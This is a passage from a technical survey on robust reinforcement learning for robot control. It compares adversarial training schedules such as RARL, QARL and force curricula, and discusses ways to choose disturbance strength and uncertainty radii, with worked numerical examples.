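| Cartpole-Swingup | 367 | 163 | 365 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 493 | 382 | 496 |

The protagonist receives the current force limit as an input. By the end of training it would have received mostly high limits, so if the tests without an adversary set this input to zero, the policy may no longer have performed well. All the robustness tests were run without an adversary, so this would have lowered the robustness score too. Leaving out these three tasks raises the Force Curriculum's average robustness gain to about 11%, compared with 13% for RARL and about 58% for QARL. The force schedule may therefore have been roughly as good as constant force, but there is still no sign that it was better.

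CAT, which Sheng, Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a less direct test of a force schedule because its adversary also works differently from those in RARL and QARL. It acts through the protagonist's own motors and searches for a harmful command at each step, while theirs are learned policies that apply outside forces. In Reddi and colleagues' version of CAT, the adversary applies no force for the first 40 of 200 rounds, then gets steadily stronger until it reaches full force at round 160. The force rises whether or not the protagonist has learned anything. CAT scored 2 on the swing-up task with rare rewards, so 40 rounds without force were probably too few.

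### Adding noise to the updates instead

Langevin training leaves the adversary at full strength but adds random noise to every update of both players' policy parameters (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, 2020). The noise lets training sample from many good policies instead of settling on one.

They illustrate the benefit of noise with a game in which the protagonist picks a number θ to maximise θ²ω² − θω and the adversary picks ω to minimise it. The equilibrium is at θ = 0 and ω = 0, but ordinary training can get stuck wherever θω = 0.5. At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, for example, the protagonist has the worst possible response to this adversary, but its gradient is zero and so gives no direction for improvement. Noise can move the players away from such points.

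In 2020, Kamalaruban and colleagues reported that Langevin training, which adds noise to the updates, outperformed existing methods on simulated robots, including the inverted pendulum on which Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. Noisy updates with the ordinary, non-robust objective also matched or beat standard optimisation of the robust objective, which suggests that part of the benefit didn't come from the adversary. In Reddi and colleagues' comparison, Langevin training ranked second in robustness but did poorly against new adversaries.

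### A later comparison

Researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than the methods they compare it with, so a test by someone else is valuable. In 2026, Wu and colleagues used QARL and RARL as baselines for a method they had built on QARL, so they had no obvious reason to favour RARL. The table gives returns against fresh adversaries on the four tasks that both papers used.

| Task | QARL, Reddi and colleagues | RARL, Reddi and colleagues | QARL, Wu and colleagues | RARL, Wu and colleagues |
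|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 336 | 308 | 254 | 258 |
| Hopper-Stand | 289 | 168 | 145 | 153 |
| Cheetah-Run | 340 | 316 | 293 | 268 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 496 | 493 | 498 | 498 |

With five seeds per method, Wu and colleagues found no clear difference between QARL and RARL, so the small advantage QARL originally had against a fresh adversary did not reappear. These results don't cover its larger advantage on robots with changed physics, for which the evidence still comes mainly from the original paper. Langevin training and CAT had lower averages than RARL on all four tasks, most clearly on Cartpole-Balance, where they scored 238 and 301.

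*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a similar temperature schedule to train a four-legged robot to avoid a moving obstacle controlled by the adversary. The robot succeeded more often during training than one trained with RARL. However, each robot faced its own adversary, and the schedule kept the first robot's adversary weak early in training, so the higher success rate is better evidence of easier learning than of greater robustness.

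### Force curricula on humanoid robots

Robotics researchers often use force schedules without a learned adversary. *FALCON* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained humanoids to carry loads, open doors and pull carts by applying random forces to their hands in simulation. While the robots walked, the horizontal forces opposed their motion. The forces were multiplied by a scale factor between 0 and 1, which rose during training.

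They first calculated how much force the arm's motors could resist in its current position. As a made-up example, suppose a joint can produce 20 N·m of torque, needs 5 N·m to hold up the arm, and the force acts 0.3 m away. The remaining 15 N·m can resist at most 15/0.3 = 50 N. The program does this for every joint and takes the lowest limit in each direction. It then divides the allowed force among the three directions so that their combined torque stays within the limit.

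When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ignored these torque limits and drew forces of up to 100 N, the schedule stalled at a scale of 0.6. Even with no force on the hands, the resulting policy had an average error of 0.42 in following arm positions, compared with 0.23 for the policy trained with the limits. Under large forces, the errors were 0.61 and 0.36. Raising the force gradually did not make up for including forces that the motors couldn't resist.

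The real Unitree G1 walked with a 1.2 kg weight in each hand and, in other trials, pulled carts with forces of up to 100 N. These tests show that training with forces transfers to a real robot. They don't show that the forces had to increase gradually, because the version "without a force curriculum" was trained with no forces on the hands instead of constant full force.

*HULK* (2026), also on humanoids, adjusts the force separately in each copy of the simulation. The force factor starts at 0, rises by 0.02 after an episode that lasts more than four seconds, and falls by 0.02 after a shorter one, so it needs at least 50 long episodes to reach full force. Because the two steps are equal, if full force is too difficult, the factor hovers around the level at which the robot fails within four seconds about half the time.

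Training can also widen the range of simulated conditions gradually. In 2019, OpenAI used *automatic domain randomisation* to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. This method widens the range of a physical property when the policy does well at the edge of the current range. *HULK* similarly starts with arm poses close to the robot's normal one and moves towards the full range as episodes get longer.

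### Losing what the robot learned early

If a schedule only makes conditions harder, the policy eventually stops training on easy ones. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) raises the force on a humanoid only while it walks well enough. Without a further rule for sampling different forces, training drifted towards large forces and the robot walked worse under small ones. *HULK* keeps 20% of its simulations free of external forces throughout training to prevent this.

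A schedule can also change how often the adversary acts. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compared a fixed probability of disturbance with one that rose linearly and an adaptive one that depended on the policy's performance. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, the linear schedule reduced performance without disturbances because the later training data contained too many disturbed episodes. The adaptive schedule largely avoided this.

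Other methods check for forgetting or try to prevent it directly. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), an earlier method with the same name as CAT, tests a network against every attack up to the current strength. When the results stop improving, the method restores the best version of the network before moving to a stronger attack. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones against attacks that get stronger in steps. At each step, it keeps the distribution of errors in the value estimates close to that of the previous step.

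*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) applies a similar idea to false observations. Each stage may include several training runs, all starting from the best policy so far, and the method skips any budgets that this policy already withstands. The paper reports that the resulting Pong player tolerated changes of up to 25/255 in its observations, compared with 5/255 for the best earlier method. The size of that gain depends on the attacks used in the test, because a weak attack can make a fragile Pong player look safe, as Sun and colleagues had shown.

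### What the threshold decides

By the end of a curriculum, the protagonist faces the same adversary it would have faced without one. As QARL's temperature approaches zero, its game becomes the RARL game with the same force limit. If that limit is too high, the best policy is still over-conservative, even if the curriculum made it easier to learn.

QARL also needs a sensible limit on the adversary's force before training starts. Reddi and colleagues set this limit separately for each task, from 0.0005 for a two-part pendulum to 600 for the robot in the maze, because larger forces made training collapse on sensitive tasks. *UACER*, which builds on QARL, keeps these limits for the same reason.

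A schedule that raises the adversary's strength only when the protagonist performs well enough may stop short of its planned maximum, and the performance threshold then determines the final strength. Suppose the robot at the bridge always goes on, and the takeover probability rises only while the robot's average return stays above a threshold. The probability stops rising at about 0.028 with a threshold of 0.5, and at 0.067 with a threshold of 0.

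The thresholds in QARL were much less demanding. On Walker-Run, the return only had to stay above 10, while the finished policies scored over 300. A threshold that low prevents a complete collapse but lets the adversary become fully competent while the protagonist is still poor. Reddi and colleagues set the threshold by hand for each type of task, and for Cheetah they raised it from 10 in an earlier version of the paper to 40 in the published one.

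When a schedule stalls, the remaining forces may be impossible to resist, or the robot may not have learned how to resist them. The torque calculation could identify the impossible forces for the humanoid whose force schedule stalled at 0.6, but there is no such simple calculation for a walking robot that has to recover from pushes over many steps.

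## How should the final strength be chosen?

If a curriculum stops when the protagonist can't cope with stronger disturbances, the final strength reflects what the training algorithm could manage. The disturbances a robot faces in use, such as wind, don't depend on how it was trained, so the choice involves two numbers. The *target strength* is the disturbance that the finished policy has to withstand, and it depends on the real system. The *training strength* is whatever setting produces such a policy, and it may be higher or lower than the target. Li and colleagues, for example, improved worst-case returns by weakening the adversary in training while keeping the test attack budget the same.

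A designer can base the target on a physical requirement, on a confidence set computed from data, or on how hard a model error would be to detect. Testing the trained policy on held-out changes to the system then helps the designer choose the training strength and see whether the target left something out.

### Requirements and estimates answer different questions

In classical control, experts usually specify disturbances or identify them from data, in physical terms such as wind or motor error (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*). If a warehouse robot has to stay upright when somebody pushes it with 50 N for 0.2 seconds, that push is the test budget. It doesn't depend on the reward scale or the amount of data.

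Combining requirements carelessly makes them too cautious. Suppose wind, load and floor slope each exceed their limit on one day in 100, independently. All three exceed their limits together on only one day in a million, so a policy that must survive all three limits at once guards against a much rarer event than one limit being exceeded.

Engineers can use data to estimate how wrong the nominal model may be, but a confidence set built from the data guards only against misjudging the conditions that were measured, not against new ones. In an invented example, the sideways force on a small drone varies with a standard deviation of 1 N, and engineers have 100 independent measurements. The 95% confidence interval for the average force is then about ±0.2 N, but the drone may still have to survive gusts of 3 N in weather that the measurements don't cover.

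### Confidence radii and their excess caution

For a robust MDP with S states and A actions, Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard radius based on Hoeffding's inequality. At 95% confidence it is

√((2/n) log(20 · S · A · 2^S)),

where n is the number of times the data contain the given action in the given state. The radius limits the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, which is twice the probability that the adversary can move. The table gives the probability it can move when there are four actions.

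| Observations of each action in each state | 5 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 6% |

With 100 states, even 40,000 observations in total (100 for each of 400 combinations) let the adversary move most of the probability.

Petrik and Russell explain that a confidence region gives a valid lower bound on the return of every policy at once, which is more than the designer needs. A bound for the policy that the robot will use is enough, and it holds as long as the set of models contains one that is at least as bad for that policy as the true model. The set doesn't have to contain the true model itself.

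Covering every likely model error can require a much larger radius than covering only the errors that reduce the chosen policy's return. Suppose ten quantities in a model have independent, normally distributed estimation errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. A ball around the estimate needs a radius of 4.3 to contain the true values 95% of the time. But if the policy's return depends on only one fixed combination of the ten, an allowance of 1.6 in the harmful direction gives the same confidence.

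Petrik and Russell propose two Bayesian alternatives. The simpler one draws many possible models from the posterior distribution (what the designer believes after seeing the data), measures how far each lies from the average, and picks the smallest radius that contains the required share of them. The other, RSVF, adapts the set to the policy. It solves the robust problem with a small set, checks whether the set is safe for the resulting values, enlarges it if not, and repeats. This loop may never finish, in which case RSVF can use the set from the simpler method.

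In a 2019 test on a single step with five possible next states, a 95% guarantee should have failed about 5% of the time. RSVF failed at that rate, but the Hoeffding and simple Bayesian sets never failed, so they were larger than necessary. In two full decision problems, none of the robust methods failed, so even RSVF was too cautious there. The Bayesian guarantees also depend on the designer's prior beliefs being reasonable.

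### Errors that the data could hardly reveal

Economists set the limit differently. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) propose guarding only against models that the available data could hardly distinguish from the nominal one. They measure this with the *detection-error probability*, which is the chance of picking the wrong model by choosing whichever of two equally likely models fits the data better. It is 50% for identical models and approaches zero as they become easy to tell apart. Hansen and Sargent (2010) use this probability in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* to keep the amount of robustness plausible.

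For a Gaussian disturbance, the calculation is short. Suppose there are 100 independent observations with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 under the nominal model and δ under the alternative. The better-fitting model is the alternative if the sample average is above δ/2, and the nominal model otherwise. The sample average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the statistician errs when it misses its true mean by more than δ/2 in the wrong direction. The probability of this is

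Φ(−(δ/2)/0.1) = Φ(−5δ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian distribution. Since Φ(−1.28) is 0.10, an error rate of 10% allows a δ of about 0.26. In the drone example, the adversary could add a steady force of 0.26 N. The ±0.2 N from the confidence interval corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, so in this case the two methods nearly agree.

With T observations, the probability is Φ(−δ√T/2), and the allowance shrinks as data accumulate.

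| Observations | Largest δ at a 10% error rate | KL divergence per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.0082 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.00033 |

The total KL divergence over all observations is about 3.3 in every row, so the designer can find the KL radius for each step by dividing 3.3 by the number of observations. Anderson and colleagues' figures for 200 observations fit the same formula, with a shift of 0.18 giving an error rate of 10% and a shift of 0.40 giving 0.2%.

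Outside the Gaussian case, the designer can find the error rate by simulation:

1. Choose a penalty coefficient, train the policy, and find its worst-case model.
2. Simulate many datasets from the nominal model and from the worst-case model, each as long as the real one.
3. Count how often the likelihood of the data favours the wrong model.
4. Raise the coefficient if the models are too easy to tell apart, lower it if they are too hard, and repeat.

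For robots, this method can leave the adversary practically powerless. A robot that records 50 observations a second collects 180,000 in an hour. If they were independent, a 10% error rate would allow a steady shift of only 0.006 standard deviations. That limit is reasonable for an error that was present throughout the recording, but not for a later change, such as a floor that becomes slippery next week. For later changes, T could instead be the number of observations the robot would make before its engineers noticed the change.

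A model can also be hard to detect and very harmful. Suppose a robot falls once in 1,000 trials under the nominal model and once in 100 under the alternative. With data from 100 trials, a statistician would pick the wrong model 23% of the time, so a 10% threshold would allow a model in which the robot falls ten times as often. An adversary that can only shift a Gaussian mean could not represent this change. Anderson and colleagues expect robustness to matter most where large shocks are rare. They also describe their test as deliberately too simple, because it compares only two models after a fixed amount of data, and they don't derive the right error rate from theory.

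### Setting the radius from prediction errors

Several methods from 2026 set the radius with *conformal prediction*, which checks a learned model's predictions against real outcomes. The designer holds back some transitions, say 99, and calculates how large the uncertainty set must be to include each real outcome. The 95th smallest of these sizes becomes the radius. A new transition then falls inside the set with at least 95% probability, provided it comes from the same source as the held-back ones.

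Seo and Bajcsy measure the size of the disturbance by KL divergence in a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions from camera images. They also exclude predictions unlike anything in the training data, because an adversary could otherwise exploit states the model has hallucinated. On a real Franka robot arm, a safety filter built this way cut failures from 44% to 13%. In a second use, where the robot samples several actions and picks one that performs well in the worst plausible case, success rose from 35% to 70%. These figures are for the whole method, of which the calibrated radius is only one part.

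The radius can also vary with the situation. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains a network to predict the shape of the model's error in each state, then uses a conformal quantile to set the scale. Outside reinforcement learning, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a function to predict a high quantile of the forecast error. For the 90% quantile, each unit of error beyond the radius adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit of radius beyond the error adds 0.1. Another term penalizes large sets.

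These methods replace the radius with a confidence level that somebody still has to choose. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly requires choosing the share of plausible action values that the set should cover. The level is also easy to misread, because a per-step level gives much lower coverage over a whole episode. If each step independently has a 95% probability of staying inside the set, all 100 steps of an episode stay inside only 0.6% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require a probability of about 99.95% per step.

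The guarantee can also fail after deployment. *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026), which studies the handling of deformable objects, has to assume that errors during control resemble those in the calibration data. A new policy may visit different states, and an adversary would seek out the states where the model is least accurate.

### Tracing the trade-off

All these methods fix the target before anyone knows what it will cost in ordinary performance. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, suggest calculating that cost first. They keep the uncertainty set fixed and score each policy by

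λ × nominal return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return,

with λ between 0 and 1. When only the rewards are uncertain, a version of linear programming finds the best policies for every λ in one pass. The designer can then look at the whole curve instead of guessing a weight.

Their 2006 example is a machine that gets more expensive to run as it ages, with uncertain running costs. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, has a worst-case cost of 29.28. The fully robust policy has a nominal cost of 18.76, about 12% higher, and a worst-case cost of 25.68, about 12% lower. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how likely bad conditions are.

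With uncertain transitions, the best policy for a given λ may depend on how the agent reached its current state. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed return of 5 or a gamble that returns 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. If it arrived by a route that is impossible under the nominal model, only the worst-case term counts, so it should take the 5. If it arrived by an ordinary route, both terms count, and at λ = 0.5 the gamble scores 6, so it should gamble. This dependence on history generally makes an exact curve impractical to compute.

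Some robustness can be gained without lowering the nominal return. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that several policies can have the same worst-case return but different returns in less hostile conditions. A designer should look for the best of these tied policies before accepting a nominal loss. Grand-Clément proves that, for a finite list of models, at least one policy with the best worst-case return can't be improved in any model without doing worse in another, but the policy an algorithm finds may not have this property.

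### Does a setting transfer?

A strength that works in one task may fail in another, as Tessler and colleagues found when they reused Hopper's α on InvertedPendulum. The penalty coefficient that gives a particular detection-error probability also depends on the model. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on consumption and asset prices, uses two models of 235 quarters of US consumption, one in which shocks last forever and one in which they slowly fade. By the lecture's formulas, a detection-error probability of 10% corresponds to a coefficient of about 6.0 in the first model and 1.2 in the second.

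| Coefficient | Error probability, permanent shocks | Error probability, fading shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 10% | 40% |
| 1.2 | about 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Using the first model's coefficient in the second makes the adversary nearly harmless, while using the second model's coefficient in the first makes it far too strong. It is better to carry over the error probability. Anderson and colleagues likewise argue that the coefficient should change with the environment if it represents doubt about the model, and stay fixed only if it represents risk aversion.

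Matching the error probability also adjusts the penalty coefficient to the reward scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, repeating the detection-error calculation gives a coefficient ten times as large and therefore the same adversary. The robustness that comes from rewarding random actions is harder to set separately because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, its radius is tied to the temperature. Changing the temperature to improve exploration therefore also changes the robustness.

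The same disturbance setting can have a different effect in a new simulator, even with the same robot. If the new simulator's time steps are half as long, crossing the bridge takes 20 steps instead of 10, and the takeover probability per step has to fall from 0.05 to about 0.025 to keep the chance of crossing at 60%. A more accurate simulator also needs a smaller allowance for model error, though the robot must still withstand the same push.

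A radius also means little without the shape of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) evaluated the same nominal policy over two kinds of set, both with a radius of 0.09. The policy's worst-case return was 90.04 when the transitions could change only through a few shared factors, and 85.46 when each state could change separately. Training for the second set raised the worst-case return there only to 86.62.

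### A selection procedure

The following steps put the target first and use training results only to find a policy that meets it:

1. Write down the disturbances that the policy must survive, the acceptable return under them, and the largest acceptable loss of undisturbed return. Use data to add an allowance for errors in the nominal model.
2. Divide the other known changes of the system into a validation set and a final test set. Hold back whole kinds of change, such as delays or uneven friction, as well as new values of familiar ones.
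3. Train policies at several strengths, from zero to clearly too strong, with several seeds each.
4. Measure every policy's undisturbed return, its return against fresh adversaries at the target strength, and its return on the validation set.
5. Discard policies that lose too much undisturbed return, and choose among the rest.
6. Run the chosen policy once on the final test set, and publish the results for every strength.

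A sweep over KL radii can stop at log(1/p), where p is the probability of the least likely outcome. At that radius the adversary can make that outcome certain, and a larger radius changes nothing. For p = 0.1, the limit is about 2.3.

The test budget in step 4 has to be the same for every policy, because if each policy faced only its own training strength, those trained against weak adversaries would look best. Suppose a robot has to withstand pushes of 20 N, and the designer accepts a 10% loss from an undisturbed return of 4,000 (all numbers invented).

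| Training strength | Undisturbed | Fresh adversary, 20 N | Worst validation change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 4,000 | 300 | 900 |
| 10 N | 4,050 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| 20 N | 3,850 | 2,600 | 2,500 |
| 30 N | 3,650 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
| 40 N | 3,100 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 60 N | 400 | 350 | 300 |

The loss limit rules out 40 N and 60 N. Of the remaining policies, the one trained at 30 N has the best worst case, although the target is only 20 N. But the designer doesn't have to accept the whole permitted loss. Compared with training at 20 N, training at 30 N lowers the undisturbed return by 200 points and raises the return under attack by 300, so it has the higher average only if the robot is under attack in more than 40% of episodes. If a return of 2,500 is enough to prevent damage, 20 N is the better choice.

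If the robot needed to score 3,500 under a 20 N push, none of these policies would be acceptable. The designer would have to try a better training method, fit stronger motors or restrict where the robot works. Lowering the target push to 10 N would improve the results in the table but would not make the robot safer.

Validation matters because a method's intended purpose is a poor guide to where it will help. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a library of 17 robust methods on 273 disturbance configurations. The robust methods beat standard ones on average, but the gains differed between tasks, and the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict its strengths. Both groups performed much worse as the changes became more severe.
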